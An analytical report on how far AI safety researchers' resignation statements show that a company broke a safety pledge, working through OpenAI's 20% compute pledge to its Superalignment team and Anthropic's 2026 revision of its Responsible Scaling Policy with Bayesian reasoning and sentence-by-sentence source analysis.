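# Judging from AI safety researchers' resignation statements whether a company broke a pledge

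## The statements and the question they are used to answer

On 17 May 2024 Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, explained in a series of posts on X why he had resigned. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had announced his own departure earlier that week. He and Leike had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI formed in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. After both left, OpenAI dissolved the team and merged its work into other research.

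When the team launched, OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike's posts did not mention this figure. CNN (2024) quoted him as writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Within days, though, news outlets reported that OpenAI had not honoured the promise. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, put Leike's complaint next to the 20% figure and concluded that OpenAI had "apparently" not kept its word.

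Outsiders have often read a departing researcher's statement, remembered something the company once promised, and taken the departure as proof that the company broke the promise. They are sometimes right, but a statement that is excellent evidence of why the researcher left can be weak evidence of whether the company kept a particular promise.

### Some terms

A resignation statement is a public text or post in which a departing employee explains or comments on leaving. A pledge is a public commitment specific enough that some observable conduct would break it. The 20% promise qualifies, since a company can give a team less than 20%. The phrase "in the best interests of humanity", which PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* quotes from OpenAI's charter, does not qualify on its own, because almost any decision could pass as an attempt to act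 that way. A breach is conduct that contradicts a pledge on a stated reading of its words. If the company openly announces that it is changing or withdrawing the pledge, that is a revision rather than a breach, though people may have good reason to resent it.

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. Safety researchers need it too. In December 2023 the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, and such experiments require training and running large models. Without enough compute, even a team with good ideas gets little done. Compute is also scarce inside a company that sells AI products, so safety researchers compete with other teams for it.

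CNN defines alignment as training AI systems to operate within human needs and priorities. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is harder to define. ABC News' *A former OpenAI leader says safety has 'taken a backseat'* loosely describes it as machines that are as broadly smart as humans, or that can at least do many things as well as people can. OpenAI defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. AI could meet one definition years before the other, which matters for any promise about what a company will do when AGI arrives.

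### The statements, 2024 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the month before Leike. Miles Brundage and Rosie Campbell followed later in 2024, and PC Gamer treated their departures and Leike's as part of one wave. In February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers had publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic, the rival that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. That September, Jacob Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

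Words in quotation marks in the table are the speakers' own; the other entries are paraphrase.

| Speaker | Post held | Date of statement | Phrase or gist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment and co-lead of the Superalignment team, OpenAI | 17 May 2024 | "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | April 2024 | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI |
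| Miles Brundage | Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, OpenAI | October 2024 | "I think I can be more effective externally" |
| Rosie Campbell | Former lead of the Policy Frontiers team, OpenAI | Late 2024 | "can pursue this more effectively externally" |
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | February 2026 | The world is in peril, from AI and from other crises |
| Zoë Hitzig | Researcher, OpenAI | February 2026 | Objected to advertising in ChatGPT |
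| Jacob Coxon | Researcher, Anthropic | 8 September 2026 | "gambling with our lives" |
| David Robinson | Lead writer of safety reports, OpenAI | 3 October 2026 | "aren't being nearly careful enough" |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | Safety and alignment staff, OpenAI (dismissed, not resigned) | October 2026 | "OpenAI must adhere to last month's public commitments" |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Lead of a research infrastructure team, Anthropic | 26 November 2026 | "no longer felt confident that the world was better off" |

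The date given for Coxon comes from Huamani's report for the Associated Press. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) give 9 September in *AISN #81*, a difference that time zones could explain. Brundage also said in his farewell that no laboratory is ready for AGI, which is what people mostly remember from it.

The entries after Coxon's come close to alleging a specific broken pledge, but most do not allege one. Robinson had led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, and overseen the safety reports on 12 launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) dates his essay in The Atlantic to 3 October. His complaint was about culture. In the passages that thezvi reproduces in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he asks readers "to look deeper than specific rules or new laws".

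Zarkesh did name a commitment. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he lists among his reservations that Anthropic removed its commitment to unilaterally pause capabilities progress under certain conditions. Anthropic made that change in a published new version of its safety policy, so he was objecting to a revision, as defined above.

The case of Korbak, Wang and Balesni comes closest. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly committed the company to giving independent safety evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI then fired the three researchers. The following week, in an open letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they urged the company to keep that commitment and not to use their dismissal as a pretext for dropping it. OpenAI, however, told the public that the three had violated policies on handling sensitive information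 and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

At that point they were asking for a pledge to be kept. The allegation that it had been broken came in November, after OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Researchers told NPR that the access was much narrower than Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The assessors could not read the company's internal messaging system, for instance, and one of the four organisations said its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with employees not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According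 to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, all three dismissed researchers now regard the programme as a retreat from the September commitment.

That makes a useful second case beside the 20% pledge. Unusually, most of the evidence for the alleged breach is public, in OpenAI's own announcement and the assessors' accounts of their terms, so an outsider can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did without relying much on the people who left. Balesni adds an inside observation, writing that in the week he left he saw outside auditors still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access.

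### Three questions that readers merge

Readers use statements like these to try to answer at least three questions: whether the company broke a particular pledge, whether it is careless about safety, and whether the technology is dangerous.

Leike's thread contains all three kinds of claim. His remark about struggling for compute bears on the pledge, and his line about shiny products is a charge of carelessness. He also wrote that building machines smarter than humans is "an inherently dangerous endeavor", which is a claim about the technology, and its truth doesn't depend on how much compute OpenAI gave his team. A reader may have good reason to be alarmed by the thread and still know very little about whether OpenAI kept its 20% pledge.

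A company that promised little can keep every promise and still be reckless. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, in three and a half years at OpenAI he never met a colleague with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or preventing nuclear meltdowns. If that is a serious failing, it is one whether or not OpenAI promised to hire such people. Conversely, suppose a company promises a safety team 20% of its compute, gives it 12%, and uses the difference to guard its models against theft. It has broken its pledge, but whether it has been careless is debatable, and some safety researchers might prefer the new arrangement.

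Whether a company is dangerous has even less to do with whether it broke a pledge. Coxon warned about both OpenAI and Anthropic, which he described as racing towards AI that improves itself. If he is right about where that leads, a company could keep all its commitments and still contribute to the disaster. Zarkesh gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for costly safety decisions, such as delaying its next large training run, but doubts that its existence has been good for the world. A reader could not infer from that view which promises Anthropic kept, or infer the view from a list of them.

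From here on, this report considers only the question about the pledge. It is the narrowest of the three questions and arguably the least important, but records could settle it, because OpenAI presumably had logs of which team used which chips. Many of AI companies' safety commitments are also voluntary, so the companies' record of keeping their word is a large part of the evidence available to outsiders.

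### How far a statement should move an opinion

How much a resignation statement should strengthen a reader's suspicion that a company has broken a pledge depends on how probable the statement would be if the company had broken the pledge, compared with how probable it would be if the company had kept it. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. Suppose the reader starts out thinking there is a 40% chance of a breach. That leaves 60% for the pledge having been kept, so the odds of a breach are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Now suppose the statement is three times likelier under a breach. The rule is to multiply:

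odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Two thirds times 3 is 2, so the odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of a breach. The probability of a breach is the first number divided by the sum of the two, 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or about 67%.

Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose 100 companies made a pledge like this one, and 40 broke it and 60 kept it. Suppose also that a researcher leaves and publishes a statement of this kind at 60% of the companies that broke the pledge and at 20% of those that kept it. That makes 24 statements from the first group and 12 from the second, so two thirds of the statements come from companies that broke the pledge. If the rates were 30% and 10% instead, there would be 12 and 6 statements, and the share would still be two thirds because the ratio between the rates would be the same.

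The 40% and the factor of 3 are made-up numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates about OpenAI. A ratio of 3 triples the odds a reader started with, which doesn't mean that a breach is three times as likely as not. A reader who began at 5% would end at about 14% after seeing the same evidence.

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence should not change the reader's estimate, and much of what departing researchers write is close to that on the pledge question. Someone who believes that superhuman AI could kill everyone will probably say so when resigning, whether or not the employer met its compute target. A ratio below 1 means that the evidence counts against a breach. Sutskever left in the same week as Leike, from the same team, and in the farewell post that Goldman and Kahn quote he expressed confidence that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial". If he would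 have been a little less likely to write that after watching the company deny his team the compute it had promised, the post counts slightly in OpenAI's favour. The size of that effect is a matter of judgement, as is nearly every ratio in this field, because there are far too few settled cases to calculate ratios from.

Most of the method consists of making that judgement less arbitrary. For a single pledge, the steps run in this order:

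1. Establish what the company promised, in its exact words, and what conduct would break it.
2. Sort what the speaker observed from what the speaker judged.
3. Find out what the speaker was free to say, given any duty of confidentiality or contract term against criticising the company.
4. Allow for who leaves, which of them speak in public, and what they might want from speaking.
5. Check the statement against independent sources and later events.
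6. Read the company's reply for whether it denies the alleged facts or talks about something else.
7. Combine the evidence into a probability that the company broke the pledge, without counting the same piece twice.

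## Establishing what was promised and what would break it

In July 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that superintelligence alignment would get a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". OpenAI had written "secured to date". Without "to date", a reader could easily take the promise as a share of everything the company would buy up to 2027, which would be far more because OpenAI was growing so fast. OpenAI never promised that larger amount, so falling short of it would not by itself show that the company broke its pledge.

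The way to avoid this sort of mistake is to go back to the company's own words and settle five questions before looking at any evidence of what the company did:

1. Who promised? An official announcement commits the company. A researcher's remark in an interview doesn't, though it may be good evidence of what the company meant.
2. What quantity or act? A percentage needs a base, and an act needs a description that some conduct would fail to meet.
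3. For whose benefit? A promise to a team is different from a promise to work on a problem, because a company can drop the team and keep working on the problem.
4. By when? Without a date, the company can always answer that it hasn't got round to it yet.
5. Who can observe the conduct? If only three executives can, a resignation statement from anyone else is hearsay on the point.

If the company's words don't settle one of the five, the reader should write down every reasonable answer and work out what would break the promise under each. People who pick only one answer tend to pick the one that suits their conclusion.

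Sam Altman's promise of September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" does well on most of these questions. He spoke for the company, he named who would benefit, and the evaluators can see for themselves what they can open. But what he promised to do is vague, since employees differ a great deal in what they have access to. The 20% pledge is harder to test, even though its number makes it look more precise.

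### The words of 5 July 2023

OpenAI states the pledge twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the opening lines, it announces a new team and says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it commits the same share of compute, "secured to date over the next four years", to the problem of superintelligence alignment.

The promise was the company's. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever signed the announcement, but they wrote as "we" on OpenAI's website. They did not make the final decisions on who got chips. Anonymous sources told Kahn (2024), for the Fortune report *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on refusals of the team's requests for extra capacity, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. Neither name is on the announcement.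 If OpenAI did fall short, the signers' lack of control over chips may partly explain why, but the promise would still be OpenAI's.

Leike explained in two interviews that summer what the 20% was a share of. He told Daniel Filan (2023), in episode *24* of Filan's podcast AXRP, that compute "secured to date" meant everything OpenAI had access to plus everything it had put in purchase orders for. He told Rob Wiblin the same thing on the 80,000 Hours podcast. So the base was a fixed amount that included chips that had not yet arrived but did not grow with later purchases. When Filan asked whether OpenAI imagined keeping roughly the same proportion as new capacity came in, Leike answered that "it depends how things go".

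One of Wiblin's listeners had already seen that a fifth of the 2023 stock might therefore be a small share of what OpenAI would own a few years later. Leike didn't dispute this, but he thought the right comparison was with earlier investments in alignment. By that standard, he called the pledge "a really significant step up", much more than a tripling.

It is less clear who was to receive the compute. Kahn describes the pledge as a commitment to provide the Superalignment team with 20%, which is a natural reading of the opening lines. In the longer formulation, OpenAI names a problem instead of a team. It then calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and adds that "we expect many teams to contribute", including by scaling methods up to deployment. Leike told Wiblin more plainly that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". He imagined his own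 researchers developing a method and another team, good at running things at scale, using much of the compute on it.

An outsider who learns only what the team received therefore can't yet conclude that OpenAI broke its word. But OpenAI described the team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer and to deal with risks such as misuse and bias, so compute spent on stopping ChatGPT from helping criminals shouldn't count towards the 20%. To defend itself on this ground, OpenAI would have to point to another group that spent a great deal of compute on controlling systems much smarter than people.

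Four years from the announcement is July 2027. OpenAI also aimed to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment within four years, but this was a goal rather than a pledge, since OpenAI wrote in the same passage that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". Leike told Filan in an interview that the team would have to tell the public if it missed the goal, because "we are accountable to that goal". OpenAI did not put this in the announcement, and Leike has since left, so it is doubtful that anyone at OpenAI still feels bound to make that admission in 2027.

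Nobody outside the company could see how much compute the work received, and the announcement contains no promise to report it. The team's leaders knew how much they requested and received. They may not have known the base, because the total of a company's chips and purchase orders is commercially sensitive. A full test requires both the amount received and the base. Kahn reports that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, so the relevant record is presumably a series of quarterly allocations compared with a single total from July 2023.

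### What "20% over four years" could mean

The timetable has caused the most trouble. One of Kahn's sources said there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or an amount that varied, such as 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. This is one anonymous account, but Leike's interviews fit it. He was asked about the figure twice within weeks of the announcement, and both times he carefully defined what the 20% was a share of but gave no timetable.

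Ordinary English allows all of these readings. A charity that dedicates £20 million to a project over four years has promised £20 million in total, to be spent at any pace. If it instead dedicates a fifth of its office space to the project over four years, it has promised the same rooms for the whole period, not a twentieth of the building each year. Chips are like rooms because they stay in place and people use them continuously. But companies budget compute rather like money, in chip-hours per quarter, so the sentence could have either meaning.

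Suppose the base was 100,000 chips. Giving alignment 20% every year means 20,000 chips for four years, or 80,000 chip-years. Giving it 5% a year means 5,000 chips for four years, or 20,000 chip-years, a quarter as much. If OpenAI owed the smaller total but gave only 1% in each of the first three years, it would have supplied 3,000 chip-years by July 2026 and would owe the other 17,000 in the final year.

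Leike's comments suggest another reading, which Kahn's source did not mention. He told Filan that the team didn't know how much compute it would use. "Maybe we need much less," he said, or maybe a lot more, in which case the team would have to go back and ask. For him, the point of the commitment was to assure the team that it would have compute if its research strategy worked. On this reading, the 20% is a reserve, and OpenAI keeps its promise by granting the researchers' requests, even if they never ask for the whole amount.

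| Reading | Observation that would break it | Could an insider have tested it by May 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | Alignment of superintelligence gets less than 20% of the July 2023 base in any year | Very nearly, since only the last weeks of year one remained |
| 5% a year for four years | It gets less than 5% of the base in any year | Only with exact allocation figures |
| Little at first, most in year four | The total still falls short in July 2027 | No |
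| Up to 20% on request | OpenAI refuses a sound request while use is below 20% | Yes, at the first such refusal |

Leike resigned a little over ten months into the first year. If we round that to ten and suppose that alignment research had been running on 5,000 of the 100,000 chips, OpenAI would have had to give it 95,000 chips for the remaining two months to bring the year's average up to 20%. Since that is nearly all the chips OpenAI had, an insider could safely have said, without waiting for July, that it had broken the pledge on the 20%-in-every-year reading. The same 5,000 chips would have met the 5%-a-year reading exactly. Kahn's main finding is that the team never got anything close to 20%. If Kahn's sources are right, and no other team made up the difference, OpenAI broke the pledge on the flat 20% reading. Their statement doesn't show whether OpenAI kept it on the 5% reading, because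 a team with its full 5% would also have been nowhere near 20%.

On the late-loaded reading, nothing that happened by May 2024 could have counted as a breach. That reading allows low allocations in the first year, so a team on 1% would have looked the same whether OpenAI meant to deliver in the fourth year, which began in July 2026, or had quietly abandoned the pledge. A public commitment is worth very little if nobody can catch the company breaking it for three years, and it would be fair to suspect anyone who first proposed this reading after a complaint.

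Still, this reading has some support, because the team's own plan called for more compute later. The researchers wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then run a very large number of copies. Leike told Filan that after two years they would want to know which techniques to use, and after three they would want to be mostly done with the automated researcher. He told Wiblin that he didn't think anything they had in 2023 was ready to run at scale. A team on that schedule would have wanted a modest amount of compute at first and an enormous amount at the end.

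Leike's other remarks fit badly with small early allocations. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes tweets in which he called the pledge the largest investment in alignment ever made and wrote that it was "probably more than humanity has spent on alignment research in total so far". When Filan asked why OpenAI chose 20% "as opposed to 5% or 80%", Leike replied that the number had to be large enough to show that the company was serious. He added that with a much larger share, people could ask whether OpenAI could realistically deliver it while still training frontier models. If he had understood the pledge as 5% a year, he had a clear opportunity to say so in this answer.

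The on-request reading fits Leike's comments best. It explains why he could call the commitment huge while saying the team might need much less, and why he had no timetable to offer. He made these comments before any dispute, when he had no reason to slant them, and some help OpenAI more than him. But they are evidence only of how one author understood the words, and OpenAI never published them as its interpretation. Outsiders without his knowledge took the announcement at face value. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, praised it as "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower" even though he was deeply sceptical of the research plan.

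The on-request reading would also have been the easiest for an insider to test in 2024, because it didn't require knowing the exact base or waiting for a deadline. Kahn's sources allege refusals of this kind. Whether to believe them depends on corroboration, but if they are right, OpenAI broke the pledge as Leike seems to have understood it. The company's defense would be that the requests were not sound, which would be awkward because Leike had expected a good plan to get the team even more than 20%.

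### Did dissolving the team end the pledge?

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, with more than three of the four years left. Contract lawyers call it anticipatory repudiation when one side makes clear, before its performance is due, that it won't perform. A builder who promises to finish a house by June, then sells his tools and emigrates in March, has in effect already broken the promise. Most public pledges by AI companies aren't contracts, but the same idea applies. Disbanding the team would count as breaking the pledge if it made clear that the compute would never come.

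If the promise was to the team, disbanding the team broke it, since OpenAI can't give the promised 20% to a team that no longer exists. If the promise was to work on the problem, it's less clear whether OpenAI broke it. According to Kahn, the company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them within OpenAI. In principle they could have taken their projects and chips with them, and OpenAI had said from the start that it expected many teams to contribute. But Kahn also reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike by describing an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future, more powerful models safe, which was the kind of research the pledge was for.

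The dissolution doesn't prove that OpenAI gave up the pledge, but it makes it much harder to believe the defence that most of the compute was planned for late in the period. A company that intends to spend most of a very large research budget in the fourth year would normally keep somebody in charge of preparing to spend it. OpenAI could make this defence credible by showing that a successor effort on the same problem had a compute budget before anyone asked about it. A general assurance that safety work continues across the company would not be enough, because OpenAI had promised the 20% on top of that work.

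### Breach, revision, redefinition and disappointment

Disbanding a team counts as revising a pledge only if the company also announces that it has withdrawn the pledge. If OpenAI had announced this in May 2024, nobody would have needed a resignation statement or an anonymous source to learn that it had dropped the pledge.

Redefinition is harder to spot. The company keeps its wording but, once somebody complains, interprets it to fit what the company did. If OpenAI had published the back-loaded timetable in July 2023, it would have been part of the promise, but if the timetable had appeared only after Leike's posts, outsiders would have had good reason to treat it as an excuse. Such an explanation might still be sincere, since people do write ambiguous sentences with something definite in mind. But it asks outsiders to trust the company on the point in dispute, so the company should be able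 to produce evidence from before the dispute, such as a budget or an internal memo. Critics can redefine pledges too, and they should be held to the same standard of evidence.

People also had hopes that OpenAI never promised to meet. Some surely expected it to keep giving alignment a fifth of its compute as it grew, and to them a fifth of the 2023 stock would look like a trick by 2026, but the pledge covered only compute secured "to date." Others may feel let down if superintelligence alignment remains unsolved in 2027. Their disappointment may be a fair reaction to how OpenAI promoted the announcement, but it isn't evidence of a breach.

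### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

The clearest example of a revised pledge is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, which it has had since September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptably low. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its competitors were doing.

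Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, about which it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then wait for a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and its own are worse.

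Anyone can establish all this from published documents. Anthropic described the old commitment in the new policy, said it was changing the commitment, and explained why. Shaya Zarkesh's letter nine months later gave outsiders no new information about whether the change happened.

The five questions reveal a weakness in the old pledge. It was conditional on what the models could do, so someone had to be able to tell when the condition was met. In its post on the new version, Anthropic (2026) admitted that this was much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because stronger models came out before such studies finished. Anthropic says it took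 the cautious course in these cases and applied the safeguards, but an outsider would have struggled to tell if it hadn't.

Some of the new commitments are easier to test. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers of its current models, every three to six months, and readers can check the publication dates. Anthropic states that the goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap are "not hard commitments", so missing one would not break a pledge, but failing to report the miss would.

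### Can a revision be a breach?

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word when it openly withdrew the pause commitment. One can argue that it didn't, because the policy was always open to change. Anthropic says it always planned the policy as a "living document", and its change log lists three updates before the 2026 rewrite. Under version 3.0, the board approves changes after consulting a separate trust, and the company publishes the new text by the date it takes effect. On this view, Anthropic promised to follow the policy in force and to be open about changing it, and it did both.

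Defenders can add that the alternatives were worse. Anthropic says it could have defined the safeguards for its most dangerous future models so that compliance was easy, but such a redefinition would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The research organisation GovAI concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, on balance, "it's better to be honest about constraints" than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

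Critics reply that a promise to stop is useful only if it holds when stopping is expensive. A man who promises to give up drinking, then announces on the first difficult evening that he has revised the promise, has been open about the change but has still not done what he said. Futurism described the pause as Anthropic's "core safety commitment". In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-executive director Sarah Myers West said she had understood the policy to mean that if Anthropic believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

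Anthropic's stated reason for the change strengthens the critics' case. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But by Anthropic's own account, the old policy applied "without regard to" what other developers did, so the promise was supposed to hold even if rivals raced ahead. If employees or executives also encouraged outsiders to see the policy as binding, those outsiders had some reason to rely on it, whatever the text allowed.

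Both sides have a point, but they are discussing two different promises. The first is that Anthropic would not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. To show that Anthropic broke it, a critic would need a case in which the company did so before 24 February 2026, while the old policy was in force. Anthropic says that it changed the policy before reaching the levels at which the requirements would have been hardest to meet. The second is that Anthropic would never withdraw the first promise. It is hard to read that promise into a policy with a change log. A record of pledges should therefore list the change as a revision, not a breach. It should also say that the revision weakened the pledge, because that is a good reason to trust the company less on other pledges it is free to revise.

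Timing also matters, because a change made long before the old wording would have required anything is easier to defend than one made the week before. By that standard, an earlier and much less famous revision looks more awkward. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, and in the same month it activated the safeguards that included that standard. Its reason, that the threats in question didn't warrant the coverage, may have been sound, but a company that weakens a standard just as it takes effect should expect questions about the timing.

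Anthropic has kept revising its policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Whether the company broke its policy therefore depends on which version was in force on the day of the alleged breach. Readers can check this because Anthropic numbers and dates its versions. OpenAI's 20% pledge had neither a version number nor a procedure for changing it, which is a large part of why people tried to work out what had happened to it from a resignation thread.

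## Separating what the speaker observed from what the speaker judged

Jan Leike's thread of 17 May 2024 is about 350 words long, and he mentions compute in just one sentence. He spends the rest thanking colleagues, explaining why he left, warning about the technology and urging OpenAI to change. Anyone who wants to know about the 20% compute pledge has to work out how much that sentence shows. The thread as a whole is alarming, which can easily affect how a reader interprets the sentence.

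### Six kinds of sentence

Nearly everything a departing researcher writes about a company is one of these, or a mixture of them:

- First-hand observation: something the speaker saw, did or received. Leike's remark that his team was struggling for compute is an observation.
- Report of others: what other people did, said or think. Jacob Coxon's post, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes it, has an example in his line that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all".
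- Comparison over time: a claim that something got better or worse. It takes two observations to support one, and speakers often supply only the later one.
- Value judgement: a claim that something is good, bad, too little or overdue. "A backseat to shiny products" is mostly a judgement.
- Forecast: a claim about what the company or the technology will do.
- Reason for leaving: what moved the speaker to go.

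A quick way to recognise an observation is to ask whether a colleague who disagrees with the speaker about safety could still confirm it. A product manager who thought Leike's research wasted computing power could still see from the logs that his team had been short of it. The same manager would probably not agree that safety had taken a back seat, and logs couldn't settle that disagreement.

When a head of alignment who has spent three years at a company thinks poorly of its safety culture, his opinion is good evidence about the culture, because he was there and knew what to look for. But readers who rely on it are trusting his standards as well as his observations. Speakers know their own reasons for leaving better than anyone else does, but those reasons are facts about the speakers rather than the company. If a researcher writes that she left because the company broke its word, readers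 learn that she believes it did, but they still have to find out whether she is right.

After sorting the sentences by type, the reader should check which ones bear on the pledge, because type doesn't determine relevance. A sentence is relevant if the speaker would have been less likely to write it had the company kept the pledge. Leike's statement that he had left the day before is a first-hand observation, but it has no bearing on compute. If he had written "OpenAI did not honour its commitment to us", that would have been the most important sentence in the thread, even though it would have been partly a judgement that depended on how he read the commitment.

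### Leike's thread, sentence by sentence

*OpenAI*, a post by the blogger Zvi (thezvi), reprints Leike's whole thread. The table follows the thread's order, with a few neighbouring sentences grouped. Words in quotation marks are Leike's.

| What Leike wrote | Type | Bearing on the 20% pledge |
|---|---|---|
| His posts at OpenAI, his last day, his team's published research | First-hand observation | None directly, but he was placed to know what the team received |
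| He loves his team, is grateful, and found it very hard to leave | Feelings, outside the six types | None |
| He joined because he thought OpenAI was the best place for this research | Reason, but for joining | None |
| He disagreed with the leaders about "core priorities" until they reached "a breaking point" | Reason for leaving | Slight, since compute may have been one of the priorities |
| He wants "much more of our bandwidth" to go to preparing for the next models | Value judgement | Slight |
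| He is concerned that OpenAI isn't "on a trajectory" to get these problems right | Forecast | None |
| His team had been "sailing against the wind" for a few months | Observation and judgement mixed | Slight |
| "Sometimes we were struggling for compute" | First-hand observation | Direct, but he gives no amount |
| It was "getting harder and harder" to do the research | Comparison over time | Some, though he doesn't give the cause |
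| Building machines smarter than people is dangerous, and OpenAI carries a great responsibility | Value judgement | None |
| Safety took "a backseat to shiny products" over "the past years" | Comparison over time and value judgement | Slight |
| OpenAI is "long overdue" in taking AGI seriously and must put safety first | Value judgement | None |
| Employees should act with "gravitas" and change the culture | Appeal, outside the six types | None |

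Leike's thread does not mention the 20% figure or the announcement that he and Sutskever signed ten months earlier, and it does not use the words "promise", "pledge" or "commitment". Other people alleged that OpenAI had broken the pledge, but Leike did not do so in these posts.

Some of the lines that sound most relevant are about something wider than the pledge. Leike lists eight areas that deserve more "bandwidth", including security, monitoring, confidentiality and societal impact. The pledge covered only one of them, superalignment. A company could provide all the chips it had promised and still give too little attention to that list. The "shiny products" line refers to "the past years", which began well before July 2023, so it can hardly be a complaint about that month's pledge in particular.

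In his sentence about compute, Leike reports a shortage but does not accuse the company of breaking its pledge, though anyone who knows about the pledge will notice the remark. He does not give the amount his team received, the amount it asked for or the name of anyone who refused. The shortage alone doesn't show whether the team received its promised share. A team with the full 20% of the 2023 stock would still struggle if its experiments needed a third, while one with 3% might not struggle at all if it had nothing ready to run at scale. Leike had said in 2023 that the team might need much less than 20% or a lot more.

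How much we can learn from the sentence depends on how we read the pledge. If OpenAI owed alignment 20% every year, the reader needs an amount, and "sometimes" doesn't give one. If OpenAI owed the researchers whatever they had good reason to request, up to 20%, a few refusals would break the pledge, so "sometimes" would be enough if the struggle came from refusals. It might instead have come from queues for scarce chips that delayed every team in the company, and Leike doesn't say which. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, the sentence is almost irrelevant, since having little compute in the first year would have been part of the plan.

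Leike's complaint about shortages still makes a breach somewhat more likely, because a team that gets what its company promised will complain of shortages less often than a team that doesn't. His silence about the figure doesn't make a breach much less likely, because his contract may have limited what he could say.

### Who made the allegation

Within a day of Leike's posts, an unnamed member of the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its compute but often denied requests for a fraction of that. Nex AI News reposted the TechCrunch story as *OpenAI created a team to control ‘superintelligent’ AI* (2024). *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running log on an online forum, lists the TechCrunch report and Leike's posts under the same date, 17 May. Four days after Leike's thread, Kahn published a fuller version of the allegation, citing about six unnamed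 sources.

Other writers then attributed the charge to Leike. Zvi, whose post contains the complete thread, writes in a summary near the top that Leike says the team's "public explicit compute commitments" were "dishonored". Later in the post, Zvi makes the connection himself in a comment on the thread, which is fair. TIME's 2024 profile of Leike, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, reported that he wrote of struggling to get computing power. In the same sentence, TIME added that this was "despite" the 20% dedication, and a reader could easily take that word for Leike's.

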